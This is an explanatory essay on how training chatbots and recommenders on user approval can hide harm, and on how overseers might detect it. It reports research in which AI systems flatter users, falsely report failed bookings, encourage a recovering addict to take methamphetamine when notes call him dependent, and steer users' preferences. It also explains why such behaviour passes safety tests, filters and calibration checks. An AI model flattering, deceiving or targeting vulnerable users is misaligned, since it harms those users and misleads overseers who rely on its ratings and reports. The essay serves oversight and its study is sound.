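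The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding by going back further, so it made GG the default again. The more extreme version, HH, had provoked a public outcry and lasted days, while the milder GG stayed in use, much as the mild dark patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment caused no backlash. Comparing HH with GG would also have understated the problem, because GG was a poor standard of honesty.

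### Why people approve of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how sycophancy affects people's ratings and behaviour. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's verdict on every post was that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The GPT-4o version they tested dated from November 2024, so sycophancy was common well before the April update.

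Two experiments then measured the effect on people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read an AI response that either defended their behaviour or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had instructions to treat participants' actions as reasonable and morally acceptable in half of the conversations, and to treat the same kinds of actions as unreasonable and unacceptable in the rest.

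| Sycophantic AI compared with critical AI | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |

(The figures are differences in average ratings, nearly all on seven-point scales. Willingness to repair combines apologising, making amends and changing one's own behaviour.)

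An overseer who looked only at the first four rows would conclude that the sycophantic AI was the better product. Participants didn't seem to notice the bias, since they described the AI as objective or fair about as often when it was sycophantic as when it was critical.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) included a third experiment, with 801 people, when they published the work in *Science* under the same title. They presented identical responses as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the responses less when they thought an AI had written them, but sycophancy changed their judgement just as much. The researchers also examined messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received a sycophantic response apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

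The experiments had no neutral AI, so part of the 9% may come from people disliking harsh criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took "neutral" responses as agreement. Another weakness is that nobody had established who was in the wrong in the real conflicts. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so the "sycophantic" answer was accurate for them. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point, though they rely on the moral views of Reddit users.

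These gains are also too small to trigger an alarm designed to catch extreme results. Unlike sales, which can double, approval has little room to rise when most users are already satisfied. In the experiment with real conflicts, the critical AI's average quality rating works out at about 5 out of 7, so even perfect ratings would have been only about 40% higher, too little to trigger a flag set at twice the base rate.

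### Ratings of real conversations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has looked for a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to look for "disempowerment" in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts rarely show whether this happened, so they mostly rated whether a conversation could have this effect.

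Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Claude tended to cause it by validating what the user already suspected, for instance by replying "CONFIRMED" to someone who believed that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Invented facts were seldom the cause.

To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, and this held for all three kinds of risk.

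When transcripts showed signs of actual harm, ratings depended on the type of harm. If users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending an ex-partner a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it, the share of positive ratings fell well below average. If they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, it stayed above average. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the classifier used regret as one of its signs of harmful actions. But it also makes sense that people who believe something false are not unhappy about it. In the December sample, signs of adopted false beliefs were more than twice as common as signs of regretted actions (0.048% of conversations against 0.018%), so ratings were less useful for detecting the more common harm.

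The study can't show that the risky responses caused the good ratings. Users chose which conversations to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The classifiers are also rough. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. Even so, if users generally disliked this behaviour, they should have rated these conversations lower.

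Averages would hide such cases anyway. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is severely harmful, and users approve of 90% of those conversations but only 80% of the rest. The harmful conversations would raise overall approval by just 0.01 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer and is used to provide a reward in training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts designed to get Claude to disempower users, choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering answers. A more careful reward than raw thumbs ratings may therefore avoid encouraging the behaviour, but it may not do much to reduce it.

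### Sycophancy when people ask for advice

Sycophancy also varies by subject. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations but roughly a third of the sycophantic ones.

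Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. In relationship conversations, people pushed back more often than average and gave only their own side of the story. Typical failures were agreeing that the user's partner was in the wrong and reading romantic interest into ordinary friendliness when users asked for it.

Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations for training. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them by the company's written principles, not by which one a user would like. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in conversations about relationships. The test was demanding because the model had to continue real conversations in which earlier versions had already been sycophantic. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between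 the two models, so the new training may not explain all of the improvement. The graders were also Claude models and may share some of the tested model's blind spots.

These figures are based on what Claude wrote, so they measure propensity. They don't show whether anyone followed the advice or would have done better without it. But they are more useful than ratings for detecting sycophancy, because a flattering answer counts against the model even if the user loved it.

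### The case for trusting satisfied users

User satisfaction is still generally useful evidence. People usually approve of an answer because it fixed their code or explained their tax form. OpenAI still considered the ratings useful after the rollback, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its spokesperson similarly told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that return visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

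An overseer who treated high satisfaction as suspicious would mostly obstruct good updates. Suppose 5% of proposed updates are seriously sycophantic, and that 90% of those raise approval, as do 60% of the others. A rise in approval then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which increases the probability that an update is seriously sycophantic from 5% to about 7%. Blocking every update that users liked would therefore reject about 13 sound updates for each seriously sycophantic one.

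Warmth can also be part of good service. A grieving person may need comfort more than a critical assessment, and adults can reasonably want a friendly chatbot. When OpenAI introduced the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users called it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Experts who compared it with GPT-4o found it safer for people in mental distress. Both reactions can be right, but a company that tracks only user satisfaction will notice the disappointment and miss the improvement in safety.

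In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also had reason to worry about usage because it faced strong competition. But the pressure resembles what Amazon faced when clearer sign-up pages reduced the number of Prime subscribers.

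### What could have settled it before launch

A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have resolved the disagreement at OpenAI, which was about why users approved.

The most direct evidence would have come from giving the model bad ideas and counting how often it endorsed them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and that OpenAI was developing its own but had not yet made it part of the launch process. Such a test needs little data. If the old version sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts and the new one in 60%, the gap would be nearly six standard errors. The absolute rate also matters, because GG was already sycophantic.

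A tester can check for sycophancy without deciding who is right by describing the same quarrel twice, once from each person's side, and seeing whether the model agrees with both. Agreeing with both is a kind of low-variance compliance, in which the model's judgment that the user is right barely changes when the user's position is reversed. A tester can also object to a correct answer without giving a new reason and count how often the model drops the answer.

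OpenAI could have learned more from the A/B test by sorting conversations by subject. If HH's ratings had risen equally for coding, factual questions and personal advice, a general improvement would have been a good explanation. A rise concentrated among people seeking approval for a plan would have pointed to flattery, though the model might also have become better at giving advice. To tell the two apart, reviewers could have compared answers from HH and an older version, without knowing which was which, and marked praise that the user's idea didn't deserve. Counting those cases would have put a number on the testers' feeling that something was off, which OpenAI could have compared with the A/B results. Asking users to rate the advice again weeks later, after they had acted on it, would have taken longer but shown whether their approval lasted.

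After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour block a release. It also committed to acting on testers' judgement even when A/B results look good. This last commitment matters most for faults that nobody has yet written a test for, such as sycophancy at OpenAI in April 2025.

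## Chatbots trained on user approval that target a vulnerable few

ChatGPT's April 2025 update flattered users in general, so many noticed. A chatbot that exploited a small group and served everyone else well would attract less attention, and its average approval would hardly change. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots that behaved this way. This early demonstration used small models and simulated users. Later studies have tested parts of it on other models and on real users, with mixed results.

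### The training loop

The main experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Williams and colleagues then repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot held a batch of conversations, starting from situations that another AI model had written.
2. A language model playing the user rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and set the rest aside.
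4. They retrained the chatbot to make replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely.

The retrained chatbot held the next batch of conversations, and the loop continued until ratings stopped rising. The loop included no check on whether the advice was good. A company could run the same loop on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users, which it can collect for free.

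### What the chatbot learned in four settings

| Setting | What the simulated users liked | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as drinking, gambling or theft | To encourage the urge and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | Hearing nothing about errors, although the booking system always failed | To report a completed booking, ignore the failure, or talk users out of booking |
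| Advice on a risky step, such as taking up smoking | The experience of going ahead | To play down the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly with any view, however extreme |

The chatbot's replies became harmful within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked about selling medicines from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot replied, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

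The settings are not equally realistic. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that booking systems don't always fail and that harmful choices don't usually lead to better ratings later in the conversation. But the booking result doesn't depend on unusual users, because no user could see that the booking had failed. A company that asked for a rating straight after the chat would count each false report as a success. It could easily catch these false reports by comparing the bookings the chatbot reported with those in its own system.

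### Targeting two users in a hundred

In those first experiments, every simulated user's ratings rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer sound advice to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two kinds. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that supported their harmful urge, and the others to good advice. The chatbot also saw notes about each user, as if from earlier conversations. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

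Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in that group and behaved properly with the rest. In one example from a model trained with 10% gameable users, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether to take some to get through the week. When notes about him described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it told him to take the drug. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it praised his progress and offered to help him find alternatives.

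The way the loop selected conversations probably helps explain why 2% was enough. A batch of 160 conversations contains about three gameable users and supplies ten thumbs-up examples for the chatbot to imitate. If the chatbot happened to encourage all three and they gave it top ratings, 2% of the users would supply 30% of those examples. Encouraging the other users would earn low ratings, so the chatbot would also learn not to encourage them.

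A chatbot can easily target users whose notes describe them as gullible, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, this time with half the users gameable. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, and the chatbot had to tell them apart by their next reply. In that version, it behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

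### Checks that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. The tests contain quiz questions, requests for feedback and unfinished sentences, but no gullible person asking for permission to gamble, so they were unlikely to elicit the behavior the models had learned.

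Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before retraining. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and started steering users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini could see that the booking had failed and had instructions to treat hiding this as deception, but it still failed to remove many of these conversations.

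Asking the chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied didn't help much either. In that reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and nobody knows how closely such text reflects what produces a model's answer.

### Larger models and real users

The same harmful behaviour appeared when Williams and colleagues trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, about three times as many as the Llama model. Whether larger models are safer seems to depend on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on three of the four settings, leaving out booking. Half of their simulated users were gameable.

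Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmful each model was with gameable users than with other users. In therapy, this gap was smaller for larger models, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap (−1 would mean the gap shrank with every increase in size). In advice and politics, the gap was bigger for larger models, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. When the researchers told the advice chatbot that it was a therapist, its larger versions were no longer worse. A safe result in one role is therefore weak evidence that the same model is safe in another.

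They also checked whether seven existing safety tests, taken before training, could predict which models would go wrong. Only a sycophancy test did so reliably, and only in the advice setting. The models' replies before training were no better at predicting this. In the therapy setting, three Qwen models started with no gap, but the smallest ended with a much larger one than the other two.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained a larger chatbot, with 70 billion parameters, on approval from real users. They rewarded it for replies likely to receive a heart emoji. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline. Its tone was more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also learned to say "bye" more often, because people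 often give a heart to a friendly farewell. The word appeared in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, sometimes when nobody was leaving.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the software company Cursor, describes retraining a coding assistant on users' responses as often as every five hours. The reward depended partly on the assistant's edits to users' code, and the assistant learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, somewhat like a chatbot steering users away from a booking. The company discovered the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

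Neither company reports checking whether its model treated vulnerable people differently, so the studies show that training on real approval produces tricks, but not that it leads models to target vulnerable people. Training on approval also doesn't always make a model less honest. In El and Zou's social media experiment with simulated readers, Qwen and Llama both gained approval, but the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen and fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama.

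### What happens to the average

Suppose that 70% of users approve of a chatbot's answers. After an update it exploits 2% of users, all of whom approve, and approval among the others stays at 70%. (These figures are invented.) The new average is

0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 100% = 70.6%.

The company compares the old and new versions in an A/B test. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of users needed for each version is approximately

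n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, 1.96 reflects the false-alarm risk and 0.84 the chance of detection. With rates of 70% and 70.6%, n is about 91,000.

A large company has enough users to detect the rise, but detecting it would not help much, because an extra 0.6 points of approval looks like a modest improvement and would not trigger a flag for unusually high success rates.

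Within the exploited group, approval rises from 70% to 100%, which a test can detect with about 25 of these users on each version. Because they make up 2% of all users, the test needs about 1,250 people on each version to include that many. That is about 70 times smaller than a test that looks only at average approval across all users. Looking at the group separately also makes the result look suspicious, because unanimous approval is too even, like the steady returns that the fraudster Bernard Madoff reported to investors.

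The average becomes even less useful as the group shrinks. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 of the Claude conversations they classified. If an exploited group were that small, the overall test would need about 3.3 million users for each version.

### Finding the right group

The easiest way to divide users is by what they talk about. Han and colleagues sorted Meta's results by use and found that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Sharma and colleagues found at least a moderate risk of disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. An overseer with limited time should probably start with personal conversations.

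Topics are only a rough guide to who is vulnerable, though. Suppose that 10% of users discuss addiction and the chatbot exploits one in five of them. Approval in this group rises from 70% to 76%, and the test needs about 860 of its members on each version instead of 25. Finding that many requires about 8,600 users on each version, still far fewer than 91,000.

An overseer can also create the groups artificially by sending the chatbot pairs of messages that differ in one sentence. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 models in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. Their chatbots were instructed to promote a particular option and had not learned to do so from user approval. In one example, an airline customer had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The customer wrote in one version that money was extremely tight, and in the other that money was not an issue.

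Jiang and colleagues counted how often the chatbot used the customer's situation to push the option it had to sell. They measured how much the sales instruction raised this rate for the vulnerable customer, then subtracted the rise for the other customer. Across nine open models, the difference was 10.4 percentage points when the vulnerable customer had money trouble and 6.7 when they were in distress. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the differences were 21.6 and 19.4 points. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the option, so this behaviour is not inevitable in recent models.

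Intuition about who is at risk can be wrong. Having nobody to talk to made no difference to how the open models treated users, and the models exploited customers who admitted knowing little slightly less than those who claimed to know a lot. Overseers using paired messages also find only the differences they think to test, and few people would have thought to compare users who like red with users who like blue.

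To find groups that nobody has thought of, an overseer can look for harmful replies first and then check what their recipients have in common. The developer is best placed to do this because it has the training conversations. Reading only the conversations with a thumbs-up would not narrow the search much, since exploited users in the example above are 2% of all users and 2.8% of those who approve. Ratings on a finer scale could help more if exploited users give unusually high scores.

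Automatic detectors can check far more conversations than people can, but they make many mistakes. Jiang and colleagues trained one that distinguished exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk with 83% accuracy when given both the customer's message and the reply. If it were equally accurate on both kinds and 2% of sales talk were exploitative, only about one in 11 flagged replies would be exploitative. The detector also missed more cases among vulnerable customers, perhaps because comforting and exploitative sentences share many words.

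### False alarms from searching many groups

Suppose the overseer divides users into 100 groups and tests each at the 5% level. If the update changed nothing, about five groups would still show a significant difference by chance. With independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so an overseer who tests this many groups will almost certainly find one that looks targeted even if the chatbot targets no one.

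The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 100 groups is tested at the 0.05% level. This keeps the risk of any false alarm at or below 5%. For the fully exploited group, the number of users needed on each version rises only from about 25 to about 50, because the jump from 70% to 100% is so large. For the group that discusses addiction, it rises from about 860 to about 2,000.

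Smaller effects may not remain statistically significant after the correction. Meta's more gently trained version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would have a 3.4% probability of arising by chance. A search through ten kinds of use would lower the threshold to 0.5% for each, and this result would miss it even if all million prompts were in one group. The evidence is probably even weaker because one person may have sent many of the prompts.

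Another remedy is to search half of the users for suspicious groups and test only those groups on the other half. If the search flags five groups by chance, testing them at the 5% level would produce an average of 0.25 false alarms. The drawback is that each half contains fewer members of any small group.

These corrections remove only false alarms caused by chance. People seeking companionship may give a chatbot more hearts because it comforts them well, and statistical tests won't filter out that increase because it is real. To tell comfort from exploitation, reviewers need to compare old and new replies without knowing which is which, the same kind of comparison that could have exposed the flattery in ChatGPT's update.

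## Recommenders that make their users easier to predict

Recommenders, the systems that choose which videos, posts or products people see, usually forecast how likely each user is to click. An overseer can compare those forecasts with what users did, since unusually accurate forecasts may be a sign that the recommender is steering users. In simulations, recommenders have learned to change their users in ways that raise accuracy or clicks, and an experiment on the social network X found that its feed changed political opinions. But a manipulative recommender can correctly forecast its own success, so accurate forecasts don't show that a system is honest.

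### Checking forecasts against clicks

Calibration is the match between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a video app makes 10,000 recommendations in a day and groups them by forecast. (These numbers are invented.)

| Forecast chance of a click | Recommendations | Clicks | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 510 | 10.2% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 888 | 29.6% |
| 60% | 2,000 | 1,210 | 60.5% |

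Each observed rate is within about half a standard error of its forecast, so the app is well calibrated.

Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Users clicked on about 26% of recommendations overall, so an app that forecast 26% for every video would also be calibrated, but its forecasts wouldn't distinguish the videos a user would like from the others. The mean squared error captures this difference. It is the average of (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The error is 0.193 for the constant forecast and 0.156 for the forecasts in the table.

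An app's prediction error can't reach zero while its users' choices are partly random. Even a perfect forecast of 60% has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the error keeps falling, either the app is getting better information about its users or their choices are becoming less random.

### Learning about users or changing them

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two ways a recommender can improve the same score. It can make better predictions, or it can change its users so that they are easier to predict. Influence can also make forecasts less accurate, as when a collision alarm prevents the crash it warns about.

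Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, imagine a ride-sharing company that wants to sell an insurer forecasts of how much drivers will use its app while driving. The company makes its forecasts, then over the next week adjusts the app's notifications to push each driver's usage towards the forecast. The forecasts then look very accurate, and drivers whom the company labelled risky have become riskier. Shmueli and Tafti present this as something platforms could do, and offer no evidence that any platform does it.

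They also show where the improvement comes from. Without any influence, the expected squared error is

noise + bias² + model variance,

and with influence it becomes

new noise + (effect + bias)² + model variance.

Noise is the variation in behaviour that the model can't explain. Bias is the true average minus the average forecast, and model variance comes from training on limited data. The effect is the average change in behaviour that the influence causes.

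Suppose a driver would use the app for an average of 30 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 12 minutes, and the model forecasts 40. If model variance is negligible, the expected squared error is 12² + 10² = 244. Notifications then raise the driver's average to 40 minutes and cut the standard deviation to 6. The error drops to 36, although the model has learned nothing about the driver.

### Forecasts that change their own results

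A forecast can influence behaviour even if nobody intends it to. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such forecasts performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining their models. When the forecasts are performative, each new model learns from data that the previous one helped to shape. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining would leave it unchanged:

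θₛ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₛ).

Here θ is a model's settings, ℓ is its error, Z is one observation, and D(θₛ) is the data that appear once the stable model is in use. In words, no other model would have a lower average error on those data.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data its own deployment would produce, so steering people can lower its error.

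Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also apply to an invented video app. Half of the app's users are football fans, who would click on a match video 60% of the time if the app had no influence. The others would click 40% of the time. The app gives a video more prominence when it forecasts a click, so each point by which a forecast exceeds 50% raises the real click rate by 0.3 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount.

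| Model | Forecast for fans | Fans who click | Mean squared error, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on users the app had not influenced | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Retrained once | 63% | 63.9% | 0.231 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

At first, fans click more often than the app forecasts. Retraining closes that gap, but by then the app's influence on fans has grown slightly. The optimal model exaggerates its forecasts because doing so pushes fans and non-fans further apart, which makes both groups easier to predict. Fans then click much less often than it forecasts. The same power to influence users can therefore produce results above, equal to or below the forecasts, depending on how the company trains the model.

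Retraining does not always reach a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does when

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. The number γ is the least the error function curves around its minimum, and β is the most its slope can change when the settings or the data change. People must react weakly enough to changes in the model that each round of retraining adjusts it less than the last. Otherwise the model may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

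### Why good calibration clears nobody

The stable model in the football example is perfectly calibrated, yet it has moved fans from 60% to 64.3%. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves more generally that, however forecasts influence outcomes, an efficient procedure can find forecasts that are calibrated, both overall and within many groups of people. Someone who saw only the forecasts and outcomes might conclude that the system had no influence and was "just a great predictor".

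The kettle shop's assistant could pass the same calibration check even if it invents shortages. If it sells in 14% of conversations and retrains on the results, it will learn to forecast 14%. An honest assistant with the same sales rate will learn the same forecast, so both will pass the check. Checking each group of customers separately doesn't solve this, because if the assistant deceives gullible customers and 40% of them buy, it can correctly forecast 40% for that group.

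Calibrated forecasts may not be good forecasts. Perdomo shows that they can match outcomes perfectly and still explain none of the variation between people. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a related example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error when each model is tested on the data it produces.

### How far a platform can move its users

Since calibration doesn't reveal influence, an overseer needs to measure influence directly. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a platform's performative power as

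P = the maximum over f of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here f is a change the platform could make, such as a new ranking rule. For each of the N users, z(u) describes what user u does now, and z_f(u) describes what they would do after the change. The formula averages the distance between the two over all users, then takes the largest average that any available change could produce.

Suppose z is the number of minutes a person spends watching political videos. If a new ranking adds ten minutes for half the users and removes ten for the rest, average viewing stays the same. But each person's viewing changes by ten minutes, so P is at least 10.

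A platform's performative power, P, limits how much it can gain by steering its users. Hardt and colleagues prove that the error of a model trained on past data exceeds that of the performatively optimal model by at most 4LP, where L measures how strongly the error depends on the data. If P is close to zero, steering can't explain a large improvement in accuracy, and the platform has probably learned more about its users.

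An overseer can't test every possible change, but a single experiment gives a lower bound on P. Hardt and colleagues suggest using evidence from platforms swapping the top two items on a page. A high P would show only that the platform can influence people, since an honest recommender that people trust would also have a high P.

### Simulated users with movable tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested whether recommenders would use such power. They simulated users whose preferences were angles on a circle, starting near 130°. At each step the recommender offered a mix of items, and users were more likely to choose those that matched their preferences. Their preferences then drifted towards ones they expected future recommendations to satisfy, though users also gave weight to their current preferences.

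Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could satisfy them more reliably then. Engagement, the recommender's score, measured how well each chosen item matched the user's preferences at that moment. A recommender could therefore raise its score by shifting users' preferences to one of these points and then recommending what they now liked.

One recommender maximised immediate engagement. Another used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to maximise engagement over many steps. Both drew users towards a single region, but the second did so much more strongly.

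Carroll and colleagues wanted to predict such shifts before a company released a recommender. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of what users had seen and chosen. The network estimated a user's next preferences, then used an assumed rule for how people choose to predict the user's next choice. It could then simulate the user step by step in a trial of a new recommender.

To judge the shifts, they also scored the chosen items by the preferences each user started with and by those the user would have developed with random recommendations. They called changes under random recommendations "natural" shifts. They also trained penalised recommenders, whose reward gave equal weight to all three scores, so that moving users far from either their initial or their natural preferences lowered the reward.

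| Recommender | Score by current preferences (engagement) | Score by initial preferences | Score by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender achieved 31% more engagement than the immediate one, but the items users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. An overseer who saw only the engagement figures would choose this recommender.

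The penalty greatly reduced the shifts, but the long-term recommender lost 30% of its engagement, a loss that many companies would resist. The figures in the table also rely on the simulation's true preferences, which nobody can observe in real people. When the neural network estimated these preferences, it gave the unpenalised long-term recommender a score of 1.28 by initial preferences, when the true score was −0.08. It still ranked the penalised version higher overall.

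Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the long-term recommender would act on its incentive, so the results don't show how common such shifts are. Their standard can also penalise good recommendations. For example, someone who discovers opera through an excellent recommender has moved away from both their initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed with a random recommender.

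### Incentives that appear during training

Krueger and colleagues found that a change in training can bring out an incentive to change users even when the measure of success stays the same. In their toy news service, the recommender's only task was to predict clicks. Showing people an article increased their interest in its subject. They also became more likely to return if they liked the top article and less likely if they disliked it.

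The experiment compared ordinary training with population-based training, which runs many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With 20 models and replacements every ten steps, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. Above 60% accuracy, models from population-based training had changed users more than equally accurate models from ordinary training.

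The selection step probably explains much of this. A model that happens to make its users more predictable will score well later, so training copies it, even though it isn't directly rewarded for changing users. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by rotating models between separate groups of users, so that one model's changes would benefit the next model. This worked in two very simple tests but not in the news service.

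Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a strategy that looks more deliberate. They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering when its recommendations differ from those it would have learned if recommendations couldn't affect preferences. They simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and rewarded a recommender for clicks across 30 political articles. Seeing articles from the opposing side made left- and right-wing users more likely to click on their own side's articles later.

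The recommender learned to use this. It showed left-wing users mainly left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, to infer their views. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not move the centrist's views this way, so it showed articles that matched them.

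A simple alternative, which made random recommendations for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever source had done best, got similar numbers of clicks. Total clicks would therefore not have distinguished the two strategies, but the order of the recommendations might have. If a recommender has already identified someone's views and then repeatedly shows them articles they are unlikely to click on, its behavior needs an explanation, though there may be a good one, such as a policy of showing people a range of opinions.

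### What real feeds change

These results all come from simulations in which the researchers decided how recommendations would affect people. Field experiments are needed to find out whether real feeds change their users.

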